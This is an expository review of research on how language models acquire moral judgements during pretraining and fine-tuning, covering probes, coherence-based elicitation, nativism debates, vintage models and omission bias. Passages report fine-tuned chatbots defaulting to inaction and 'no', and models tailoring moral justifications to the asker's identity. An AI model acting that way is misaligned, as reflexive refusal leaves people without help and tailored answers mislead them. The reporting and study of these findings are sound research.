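The developers of OLMo-2 1B published copies of the model saved during pretraining. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied 37 of these copies, saved every 1,000 training steps from step 0 to step 36,000. By the last copy, the model had been trained on about 76 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each copy, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe, a simple classifier whose only input is the model's internal activity, to tell the two sentences in a pair apart.

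The easiest pairs differed in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". After 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, the probes averaged 76 per cent accuracy, and they eventually reached 96 per cent. That is only ten points above the score of a classifier based solely on which words a sentence contained.

Harder pairs kept the action the same and changed a milder word that altered its moral character. For example, someone lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. On these pairs the probes did not reach 70 per cent until about step 5,000, and they levelled off at 77 per cent. To find out whether the probes were just memorising words, Reblitz-Richardson trained them on three types of pair and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of their decisive words. With the fully trained model (about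 2.2 trillion tokens), the probes got 85 per cent right, compared with 60 per cent for a classifier that used only the words. With the untrained model they did little better than chance, so the information must have come from the text and not from the probes or the design of the network.

The probes could still be detecting whether a situation is pleasant. They can't be relying only on single pleasant or unpleasant words, because in one pair the better act is giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger rather than a wealthy one, and "hungry" is the gloomier word. But a sister who ends up safe is in a more pleasant situation, as well as a morally better one, than a sister who ends up hurt. Reblitz-Richardson also left for later work the question of whether the probes still work when the examples are paraphrased.

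Reblitz-Richardson found that the six moral directions also changed during pretraining. Their average similarity rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 at step 5,000, then slowly declined to 0.29. The model apparently learned early what moral sentences have in common, then became slightly better at telling the different concerns apart.

### Getting verdicts without giving labels

All these methods depend on examples that people have labelled. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried to get moral verdicts from four base models without such examples.

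The obvious way to test what a language model has learned about morality is to prompt it for a moral judgment. A prompt might describe feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, add the claim "What I did was clearly wrong", and end with "I think this Claim is". The model's answer is whichever of "True" and "False" it assigns the higher probability of coming next. Base models do badly at this, but they may have learned more than their answers suggest, because they are trained to predict the next words in a text, and those words are often somebody's mistaken opinion.

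Alizadeh and colleagues therefore used elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it has already learned without teaching it anything new. Their method, internal coherence maximization, comes from earlier work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. It searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model:

1. Label a few scenarios "True" or "False" at random.
2. Pick another scenario, or return to an earlier one, and propose a label for it.
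3. If the new label contradicts another, for example by making A better than B when B is already better than A, try the consistent ways of labelling the two.
4. Score the whole set. For each scenario, find the probability the model gives to its label when the prompt contains all the other scenarios with their labels. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities and subtract a penalty for contradictions.
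5. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it doesn't, keep it only occasionally, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
6. Repeat until all the scenarios have labels.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. If the labels for ten scenarios follow a pattern the model recognises, it might give each label a probability of 0.9 given the other nine, and the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the labels are haphazard, each might have a probability of 0.5, and the product is about 0.001. The search therefore moves towards labels that the model can predict from each other.

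The table shows how often the verdicts matched the human labels in ETHICS.

| Type of question | Model | Base model asked directly | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Everyday morality | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Duty and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | About 58% | 80% |
| Duty and justice | Llama-3.1-70B | Under 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarian comparisons | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |
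| Utilitarian comparisons | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian comparisons | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |

On a sample of 2,024 judgements from the Norm Bank, the search reached at least 81 per cent with every model. Asked directly, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance and that of Llama-3.1-70B got about 75 per cent. The fine-tuned chat versions scored roughly eight points higher but still did worse than the search, even when their prompts included many examples with human labels. So when a chatbot gives better moral verdicts than its base model, we can't infer that fine-tuning taught it the difference between right and wrong, because fine-tuning may only have taught it to answer questions.

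The gain was small for utilitarian comparisons, which Alizadeh and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. But their example compares how pleasant it is to play hide-and-seek with a little brother who giggles every time and with one who gets tired enough to take a nap without whining. Parents might well disagree about which is more pleasant, and neither answer is immoral.

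The 96 per cent score for everyday morality measures agreement only on cases that most people find clear, because ETHICS excludes scenarios that its raters disagreed about. The scenarios it kept had also been public for years, and a model trained on them and their answers could easily label them coherently.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models would affirm the same human rights for 213 groups of people, such as immigrants and the homeless. Base models failed in 12 per cent of cases, chat models in 10 per cent and the search in 4 per cent. All of them did better when the claim was that a group *should have* a right than when it was that the group *has* it. Some failures may therefore not be moral mistakes, because denying that poor people have a certain right may be an accurate description of the world. The difference also suggests that the models learned to distinguish what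 people think ought to happen from what does happen.

### Which side is "wrong"?

In the example of Nora's lunches, two minus signs reversed her preference for cake without changing her behavior. The coherence search has a similar symmetry, because swapping every "True" and "False" in a consistent set of labels can produce an equally consistent set. A capable model that sees dozens of reversed answers will also predict that the next answer will be reversed. Coherence alone therefore can't determine which half of the scenarios are the wrong acts.

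The model's knowledge of words breaks the tie. Its training text uses "true", "false" and "wrong" in an enormous number of sentences, so it probably assigns the normal labels a slightly higher probability than the reversed ones. A small difference is enough because it compounds across scenarios. If each normal label had a probability of 0.9 given the others, and each reversed label 0.8, then with 100 scenarios the normal set would be (0.9/0.8)¹⁰⁰, or about 130,000, times as probable as the reversed set.

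The same knowledge probably determines how the search divides the scenarios. The search could sort them just as consistently by whether they mention an animal or end happily. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods relying only on consistency often pick out irrelevant features like these. Requiring the labels to predict each other helps, but an irrelevant feature can also meet this requirement. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the method seems to work only when the concept is already salient to the model. A prompt that contains the phrase "clearly wrong" makes wrongness very salient.

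Researchers could separate the two contributions by replacing "True" and "False" with meaningless words and removing "wrong" from the prompt. If the search still divided the scenarios into right and wrong acts, moral wrongness would be one of the most natural ways for the model to sort them. The search would have a fifty-fifty chance of labeling the two groups correctly, so its accuracy would be either very high or very low. If it divided the scenarios in some other way, the original result must have depended on the word "wrong".

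The search is unsupervised in that nobody provides the answers, but people still provide the question, in words whose meaning the model learned from other people. A learner that adopts a community's vocabulary in this way takes on part of the community's prior, an advantage that the observer of Nora's lunches did not have.

### Verdicts and reasons

A learner could match people's moral verdicts without understanding the reasons for them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2026) compares this to a program that perfectly predicts people's answers to arithmetic problems. The program would reproduce their errors, such as thinking that division always makes numbers smaller, and we would not call it good at mathematics. The paper defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) divides this competence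 into understanding moral concepts and reasons, and shaping one's behaviour accordingly. The evidence on base models concerns only the understanding.

Reasons matter even for a learner that only has to sort acts, because they determine how it will judge unfamiliar cases. Two learners may agree that it is wrong to read someone's diary, one because it violates privacy and the other because sentences about secretly reading diaries usually end badly. They will disagree about a man who secretly reads his daughter's diary, discovers she is in danger and saves her life. Kilov and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which researchers reversed language models' verdicts by rewording the scenarios without changing anything morally important, so the models had evidently learned something about the wording as well as the acts.

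Kilov and colleagues compared six fine-tuned models with members of the public in two experiments. Each model or person read a moral scenario, listed the features that mattered, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then judged pairs of answers without being told who or what had written them. The first experiment used 12 published scenarios, and the second used 12 new ones that avoided morally loaded words and hid the important facts among irrelevant details.

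With the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the public at anything, and four did better at identifying the features that mattered. With the new scenarios, three of the six models did worse at identifying these features. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply that judges would prefer its list of features to the human list 53 per cent of the time with the published scenarios and 41 per cent with the new ones. But no model did significantly worse than the public at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

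The reversal suggests that ordinary test scenarios make the task easier for models, since whoever writes a three-sentence dilemma has already left out nearly everything irrelevant. It could also mean that the published scenarios were in the models' training data. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because the second set was both new and more cluttered. The human answers were also better than average, since the researchers picked the best of several for each scenario. Much stronger models have since replaced all six. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on the new scenarios, so either philosophical training doesn't help with this task or the judges couldn't recognise better answers.

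Most researchers have not looked for this kind of weakness. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 of them scored verdicts against some reference standard, such as crowdworkers' opinions. Nearly all used scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. About half asked the models to justify their verdicts, but none tested whether the verdicts depended on the stated reasons. A simple test would change only the fact given as the reason and check whether the verdict changes. If a model's stated reason that a father was wrong to read his daughter's diary is that she had not agreed to it, the verdict should change when she hands him the diary and asks him to read it.

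## Do language models show that no built-in moral prior is needed?

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network with no part designed to handle morality. A transformer has a general mechanism for relating the words in a passage to each other, and its developers train it to predict what comes next. Base models nevertheless learn to distinguish cruelty from bad manners, and their judgments on clear cases can match most people's. An empiricist can therefore argue that learners don't need a built-in moral prior to acquire moral concepts.

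The argument assumes that models have learned moral concepts and not just the tone of moral words, which is less certain than it appears from their verdicts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for internal features that respond specifically to moral contrasts between sentences. In some small models, removing these features weakened the moral contrast by 5 to 10 per cent and affected other kinds of contrast less. These features may still respond only to how pleasant or unpleasant moral words are. Even if models can sort acts roughly as people do, it is unclear what this implies about children.

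### Phones and pigeons

Linguists and philosophers have long argued about the same inference for grammar. The two disputes are logically independent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* notes that people who are nativists about one subject are often nativists about others. Its supplement, *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (2026), explains that a model's success is mainly a possibility proof. If a model without innate grammar learns a rule from data, some learner can do so, but children may still learn it another way. A phone can find the way from Rome to Vienna without sensing the Earth's magnetic field, but that is no reason to think pigeons don't sense it. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, which draws on the study of animal behaviour, argues on similar grounds that language models' performance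 has only narrow relevance to human nature.

Showing that a model can learn moral distinctions without innate help still matters, because poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments depend on the claim that such learning is impossible. Dwyer thinks that children's experience contains too little evidence for them to learn certain moral distinctions this way. A model would refute her if it learned those distinctions from the same experience, but not if it needed much richer experience.

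Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, calls a system nativist if it starts with features specific to particular subjects and empiricist if it starts with only general ones. Long is unconvinced by arguments that human-level AI must be nativist, because they are modeled on arguments about how little data children have, and machines often have far more. He also thinks evolution counts against these arguments, presumably because it produced human minds, and whatever innate structure they have, without starting from any such structure. Whether to build in knowledge is then a practical choice, and here Long appeals to what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods relying on large amounts of data and computation keep overtaking systems with hand-built knowledge.

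Long argues that children's lack of data doesn't show that machines need innate structure, since machines can learn from more data. For the same reason, the success of machines doesn't show that children can do without innate structure. Long's argument from evolution also doesn't count against nativism about children, since children could inherit whatever was learned through evolution.

### Two million years of listening

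Children hear between two and seven million words a year, according to an estimate cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) lists three estimates of the total by age five, which range from 6 to 60 million. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts the total at about 100 million words for a 13-year-old and about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, a model from Meta, which is about 150,000 times as much.

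Some moral distinctions need much less text. Reblitz-Richardson's probes could separate the easiest moral sentences after two billion tokens of training, but even that is 20 times what a 13-year-old has heard.

The content of a large model's training text matters as well as the amount. That text probably includes explanations of double effect and many discussions of trolley problems. If the model distinguishes Ned, who uses a man's body to stop the train, from Oscar, who kills a man as a side effect, it may simply be repeating an answer from the text. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) makes a similar complaint about grammar and reasoning, pointing out that young adults pass the entrance test for American law schools without reading trillions of sentences.

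A fairer comparison would use a model trained on a child-sized corpus, and there seems to be only one moral test of such models. In *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) trained two small models on 10 million words, mostly subtitles, conversations, books and encyclopedia articles. They tested both on ETHICS, the benchmark of short moral scenarios. They gave one model, Zlata, 15 solved examples in its prompt, and fine-tuned the other, Bebeshka, on labelled examples of each kind of question.

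| Part of ETHICS | Zlata, examples in the prompt | Bebeshka, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 50.7% | 64.6% |
| Duty | 49.6% | 71.4% |
| Virtue | 72.0% | 74.1% |
| Utilitarian comparisons | 50.3% | 69.0% |
| Everyday morality | 53.3% | Not tested |

Guessing would get about half the answers right, so Zlata showed almost no moral knowledge on four of the five parts. The virtue questions ask whether a character trait fits a scenario, and only one trait in five does, so a model could score 80 per cent by always answering "no". Bebeshka did better, but like Delphi, it had learned from moral labels, so we can't tell from its scores what it learned from ordinary text.

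These results give nativists little support either. Zlata has only 66 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and may have been unable to use examples in a prompt. Much larger base models also do badly when researchers ask them directly, although other methods show that they have learned more. Nobody seems to have tried those methods on a model trained on a child-sized corpus.

### Text written by people with morals

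Language models also learn from text written by people who already have moral concepts. Suppose children are born expecting rules to forbid acts rather than outcomes. Such rules would then be easier to pass on, and after many generations, laws, novels and advice columns would be full of them. A model without this expectation could learn the rules from the text alone, but its success would depend partly on the innate moral prior of the people who wrote it.

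This objection weakens any inference from models to human nature, but it doesn't help much in determining what an individual learner needs, because children also learn from people who have moral concepts. If a model gets the prior from adults' words, a child may too. The objection matters more for the origin of morality, since the first people to have moral concepts had nobody to learn them from. We can't find out how they did it by studying a model that learned from their descendants' writing.

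If models get their morals from text, text from another period should produce different morals. Several teams have now trained models only on old documents. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these "vintage" models in *Introducing talkie*. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences about topics such as contraception, the death penalty and married women taking paid jobs. The two models' completions took opposite sides on ten of them. One of talkie's completions called it justifiable to hit a misbehaving child, "because it prevents him from doing worse".

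Ten out of 12 overstates how different the two models' morals are, because the researchers deliberately chose contested topics, some of them because public opinion had changed so much. GPT-5.5 had also been extensively fine-tuned. It avoided taking a position in almost a third of its first answers, so the researchers then required a positive or negative verdict. Talkie is also an imperfect record of its time. Its verdicts agreed with the majority in the oldest available Gallup polls on only five of eight topics, though those polls were taken between 1936 and 1969. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that talkie can also name the president of the United States in 1936, so its training data must include some later text. But later text would tend to make the two models more alike, so it can't explain their disagreement.

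Language models also learn the prejudices in their training text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave the smaller model a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", it produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness.

It seems hard to get the same effect by other means. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that a modern model shown examples of old prose still didn't write in the style of the period. After fine-tuning, an automated judge couldn't distinguish the output from authentic period text, but human readers could. They tentatively conclude that simulating historical perspectives may require pretraining on historical text.

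Luo and colleagues trained a model on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, then fine-tuned it on answers taken from documents of the same period to keep modern opinions out at that stage. They tested its general abilities and its knowledge of historical events. Researchers could now make a cleaner moral comparison by giving its base version and a modern base model the same moral scenarios, including ordinary ones about theft and cruelty not chosen for being controversial.

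Training a model on old text can show that its verdicts depend on its sources, but it can't show what a model would learn without human moral concepts, because Victorian writing also contains them. Finding that out would require training a model on text with the moral content removed, and no one appears to have done this.

### What the network contributes

The empiricist argument also fails if transformers have a moral prior that nobody noticed. They certainly have some prior. Goldblum and colleagues found a preference for simple patterns even in untrained networks. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes a wider "simplicity bias" hypothesis, which holds that the usual training procedure tends to produce structurally simple representations, and that these usually generalise well. The preference for simple patterns appears to be domain-general,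 since it shows up with both number sequences and airline delays.

Transformers could have more specific biases too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that engineers designed them for language, with a mechanism that links distant words in a sentence, and that this could amount to a bias towards the kind of structure Chomsky thought innate. To test for a bias, Warstadt and Bowman suggest checking whether a network tends to adopt the same hypothesis in many environments. In 2020, Tom McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen found no bias towards such structure in several kinds of network. But in 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues found that language models learned human-like languages more easily than artificial ones with rules that no human language has, such as reversing every sentence. Anyone who uses language models as evidence against nativism has to explain this difference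 by something general, such as how easily a language compresses.

A thought experiment shows that a language model starts with no prior about moral *content*. Before training, the model represents each word or piece of a word by random numbers, so nothing distinguishes "cruel" from "purple". If we swapped these two words throughout the training text, the model would learn about "purple" what it would otherwise have learned about "cruel", apart from chance differences due to the random starting numbers. An untrained model can't have a built-in assumption that cruelty is wrong, because nothing in it links any word to cruelty. A baby is different, since evolution could have made her respond to the sound of crying.

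The swap doesn't rule out a bias about the form of rules. A network might learn "do not do it" faster than "do not let it happen", perhaps because the first needs a shorter description. Researchers could test this by training new networks on invented rules of both kinds, with equal evidence for each. A preference for the first kind would help a network learn moral rules, but it would not be a moral prior if it also appeared with rules about chess or plumbing.

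Some people conclude that language models vindicate rationalism, an older view related to nativism, because the models need built-in biases to work. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) replies that this depends on the kind of empiricism in question. By Long's definition, a learner whose only bias is towards simplicity counts as empiricist. Buckner likewise thinks deep learning supports a moderate empiricism.

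### Would every learner find the same moral concepts?

General biases might be enough if moral concepts are easy to find. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has done most to develop, holds that many different learners will converge on the same concepts because the world, or the data they learn from, favours them. For example, a visitor from another planet would probably group trees together, because knowing that something is a tree lets her predict much else about it. The data alone can't make learners converge. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, so the learners must also share some general prior, such as a preference for simplicity.

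Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, report evidence that vision models and language models represent items more similarly as they get larger, although one kind learns from images and the other from text. They measure similarity by comparing which items each network represents as close together. They suggest that networks are moving towards a shared statistical model of reality. This could be because networks have a simplicity bias, or because fewer representations work well when a network has to do more tasks. But *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* notes that it is unclear how far the convergence extends.

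Moral concepts could be an exception, since they depend on how people live together and not only on the physical world. But every community has to deal with violence, broken promises and people who take more than their share. A learner trying to predict how people will react would benefit from grouping these acts together.

Different language models represent values in similar ways, but this is weak evidence because they learn from much the same text. They would agree even if their moral concepts were peculiar to English-language websites. Reblitz-Richardson thinks that how a model arranges moral concerns reflects the statistics of its training text. A single model may not have one stable morality either. Yu and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

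Stronger evidence would come from models trained separately on the writings of communities that had little contact with each other. Researchers could identify the moral categories in each model, translate a set of new cases, and check whether the models grouped them the same way. To confirm the hypothesis, models of different designs would have to agree, agree more as they improved, and agree more about moral categories than about obvious matters of custom, such as which clothes are formal.

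Cultural variation counts against the hypothesis, but how much depends on what varies. The Mbuti condemned theft from each other but reportedly allowed theft from villagers. Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave different answers about hitting children, but talkie's answer justified hitting a child as a way to prevent something worse. Learners could therefore converge on basic ideas such as harm and theft while disagreeing about who is protected and what counts as an excuse. The hypothesis would then have the weakness that Prinz found in innate moral templates, because culture would still supply most of the content. A community that didn't treat harm as a reason against anything would be a much stronger counterexample than one that permits more kinds of harm.

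### An experiment that could decide

The best test would give a model roughly the evidence a child has, without the part that nativists say children don't get. Yang and colleagues have done this for grammar. They trained several kinds of model on 10 to 100 million words and varied whether the text contained direct examples of the constructions they tested. In the child-sized versions, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. One construction was the yes/no question. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the main clause's "is" to the front, rather than the first "is" in the sentence. By the team's count, only 0.22 per cent of the sentences children hear show which of these rules is correct.

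The models did better than chance after only 10 million words, which is evidence that innate grammar isn't the only way to learn such rules. But they improved more slowly than children with more text. Three added biases, two about language and one general, all improved the models' grammar overall, but none consistently closed the gap with children on the constructions in dispute.

A moral version could test the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect:

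1. Collect 10 to 50 million words like those that children hear by the age of five.
2. Remove every passage in which someone excuses a harm because it was a side effect, or condemns it because it was a means. In a control version, remove the same amount of unrelated text.
3. Train several kinds of model on each version, with and without an added bias towards the distinction.
4. Test the models and five-year-olds on new pairs of stories like those about Ned and Oscar, worded so that neither story sounds gloomier.

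If both the children and the models without the added bias or the missing passages drew the distinction, there would be little reason left to think it innate. If only the models with the added bias succeeded, nativists would have better evidence than they have now, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because seeing faces and hearing people cry might help children in the same way the bias helps the models. If the children failed to draw the distinction, there would be no ability to explain at that age.

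The second step would be the hardest. Ramezani and colleagues mainly found moral sentences by searching for moral words. But a father who explains that he had to run the vacuum cleaner, although he knew it would wake the baby, may not use any, so such a filter could miss passages it was meant to remove. Success would also be hard to interpret. The philosopher Gabe Dupre, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement, doubts that language models learn the same grammar as people, because text reflects speakers' beliefs and intentions as well as their grammar. Moral text similarly reflects politeness, hypocrisy and the needs of a good plot. A model could therefore match children's verdicts by following a different rule. A match would show that a general learner can acquire the concept, but not that children's minds work the same way.

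Models could also learn from more than text. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a camera that one child wore over about a year and a half. It learned to match words with pictures of objects about as well as a leading image classifier trained on far more data. Similar recordings would capture some of the tears and angry voices that come with a child's moral lessons.

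Researchers have barely begun the moral version of this experiment. Proskurina and colleagues tested models trained on a child-sized amount of text, but they didn't remove any moral evidence or compare the models with children, and no one else seems to have done either.

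## Which moral dispositions appear only after fine-tuning?

Base models learn to classify many acts as right or wrong, but they will also complete a half-written scam letter. Chatbots, which have been fine-tuned, usually refuse. Fine-tuning seems to supply some of a model's moral dispositions, while others depend heavily on its pretraining data. For several dispositions, nobody has compared the model before and after fine-tuning.

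### When is a base model "unprompted"?

A base model given the question "Should I tell my wife that I lost our savings?" may continue with an advice columnist's reply, a comedian's punchline, or more questions, as if from a questionnaire. It has no default speaker, and anything a researcher adds to get a usable answer also affects who seems to be talking. Fine-tuning gives the model a default speaker, the helpful assistant, so its answer shows what that speaker tends to say.

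Researchers usually fix the format or the role and then average over many questions or wordings. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, put the word "Response:" after each question. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, told each base model that it was an AI and asked each question in eight formats. They used four layouts, each with the two possible answers in both orders, because small models often favour whichever answer comes first. These methods measure how a model behaves in one role, and the same model could have a different disposition in another.

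The moral disposition a model appears to have also depends on the question it is asked. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six fine-tuned models answered three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it?" They nearly always answered that reporting was right, but predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the criminal was close to the witness. Their answers about themselves were closer to their answers about what is right than to their predictions about people. A base model might answer the third question either way, depending on how it interprets "you", but the experiment included no base models.

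A reasonable working rule is that a base model has a disposition if the disposition appears across many prompts that give the model a role but no moral instructions. Not finding a disposition this way is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. If a base model doesn't treat the prompt as a question to answer, it may choose almost at random, which looks the same as having no disposition.

### How models acquire opinions

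Fine-tuning usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. Bhatia and colleagues studied which stage gives a model its values. They asked four base models, and copies saved throughout fine-tuning, 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each copy answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

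Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. That probability was within the margin of error of its peak after 9 per cent of the training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and answers, raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15.

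The stances in the two datasets explain the difference fairly well. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, probably because they came from GPT-3.5, which often gave answers that took no side. In Alpaca, 67 per cent were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also learned opinions from them.

Standard preference data changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, but less so for climate change, where one training method raised the probability of support by 0.27. They argue that the effect is generally small because the two answers in a pair tend to express similar values and differ mainly in length, tone or style.

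The arithmetic of comparisons shows why this matters. Suppose the reward for an answer is the sum of one number for its style and another for its stance. If both answers take the same stance, the difference between their rewards is

(style₁ + stance) − (style₂ + stance) = style₁ − style₂.

When both responses in a preference pair take the same moral stance, the stance's contribution to the reward cancels, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A model therefore can't learn which stance people prefer from such pairs, however many it is trained on.

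To test the explanation, the researchers generated pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and labelled the supportive answer in each pair as the better one. The results depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, raised support for immigration by 0.53. A variant called SimPO, which largely stops adjusting the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a fixed margin, raised it by 0.15. A third method, PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, had no effect, but weakening this penalty allowed larger changes. When the researchers swapped the labels so that opposition was better, direct preference optimisation only partly shifted the model towards opposition, because the model initially leaned towards support.

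So a model's opinions after supervised fine-tuning act as a prior for the next stage, and preference data can change them only if the paired responses differ in values. But Bhatia and colleagues measured stances on public issues, which are a small part of morality. A model that becomes neutral on immigration may have learned to avoid arguments, and its neutrality is little evidence of whether it would help someone cheat a relative. The study also deliberately does not cover which values come from pretraining.

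### Doing nothing and saying no

Omission bias is a tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. People have it to some extent, and it appears throughout human writing, in rules that forbid doing harm without requiring anyone to prevent it. If models learned it from text, base models should have it.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some were about whether to break a moral rule for a greater benefit, and others set self-interest against the common good. The models were more altruistic than people but also more inclined to do nothing. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, found the same preference for inaction. They also found that the models, unlike people, tended to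 answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. The last study used everyday problems from a Reddit forum, so the biases extend to ordinary situations.

An example in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* shows how altruism and a preference for inaction combine. Suppose you hate your job but it helps many people. "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" offer the same choice, but the first presents quitting as the action and the second makes staying the "yes" answer. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The four models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25 per cent of the time when it didn't. If the two effects simply add up, the models would choose the altruistic option about 75 per cent of the time without a preference for inaction,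 and that preference adds or subtracts about 25 points. A researcher who asked only about helping by acting would have concluded that the models are about as altruistic as people.

The models' bias towards "no" was also large. According to 404 Media, it ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 per cent, while people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between opposite wordings of a question.

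Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to find the source of both biases. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the chatbot version had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". The base version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots.

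Centaur makes this comparison much more convincing because it had learned to answer the questions in psychology experiments and still lacked the two biases, whereas the base version might have seemed unbiased only because it answered erratically. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always produce these biases. Something about chatbot training probably does, perhaps raters' preference for cautious answers. But the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't identify which examples or preferences were responsible.

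Later work suggests that chatbot training does not have a uniform effect. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight fine-tuned models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first scenario, the question is whether you will have the friend kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will answer the reverse. Answering "no" both times means letting the deer live in one case and die in the other, just to avoid acting.

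| Model family | Smaller model: "no" to both | Larger model: "no" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters) | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion) | 27% | 17% |

These rates are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a model gave opposite answers when it played adherents of different moral philosophies. In a random sample of all their scenarios, the average rate was 17 per cent instead of 30. A more serious problem is that "no" means inaction in both versions of every scenario. A model that answered "no" to everything would get the highest possible score for omission bias, even if it had no view about actions and omissions. The benchmark can't separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, so larger models may have less of either or both. The benchmark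 also includes no base models.

Even when a bias appears only after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data may not have taught it. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, each on its own usual instruction data and on the other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases, including a preference for the status quo. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

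Some of these biases barely showed before fine-tuning. One test measured how far a believable conclusion affects judgements of an invalid argument, on a scale from −1 to 1. After fine-tuning, OLMo's score rose from 0.00 to 0.53 and T5's from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. The same could be true of the preference for inaction. One could test this by giving several base models the same chatbot training and checking whether they end up with equally strong preferences.

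### What models read about AI

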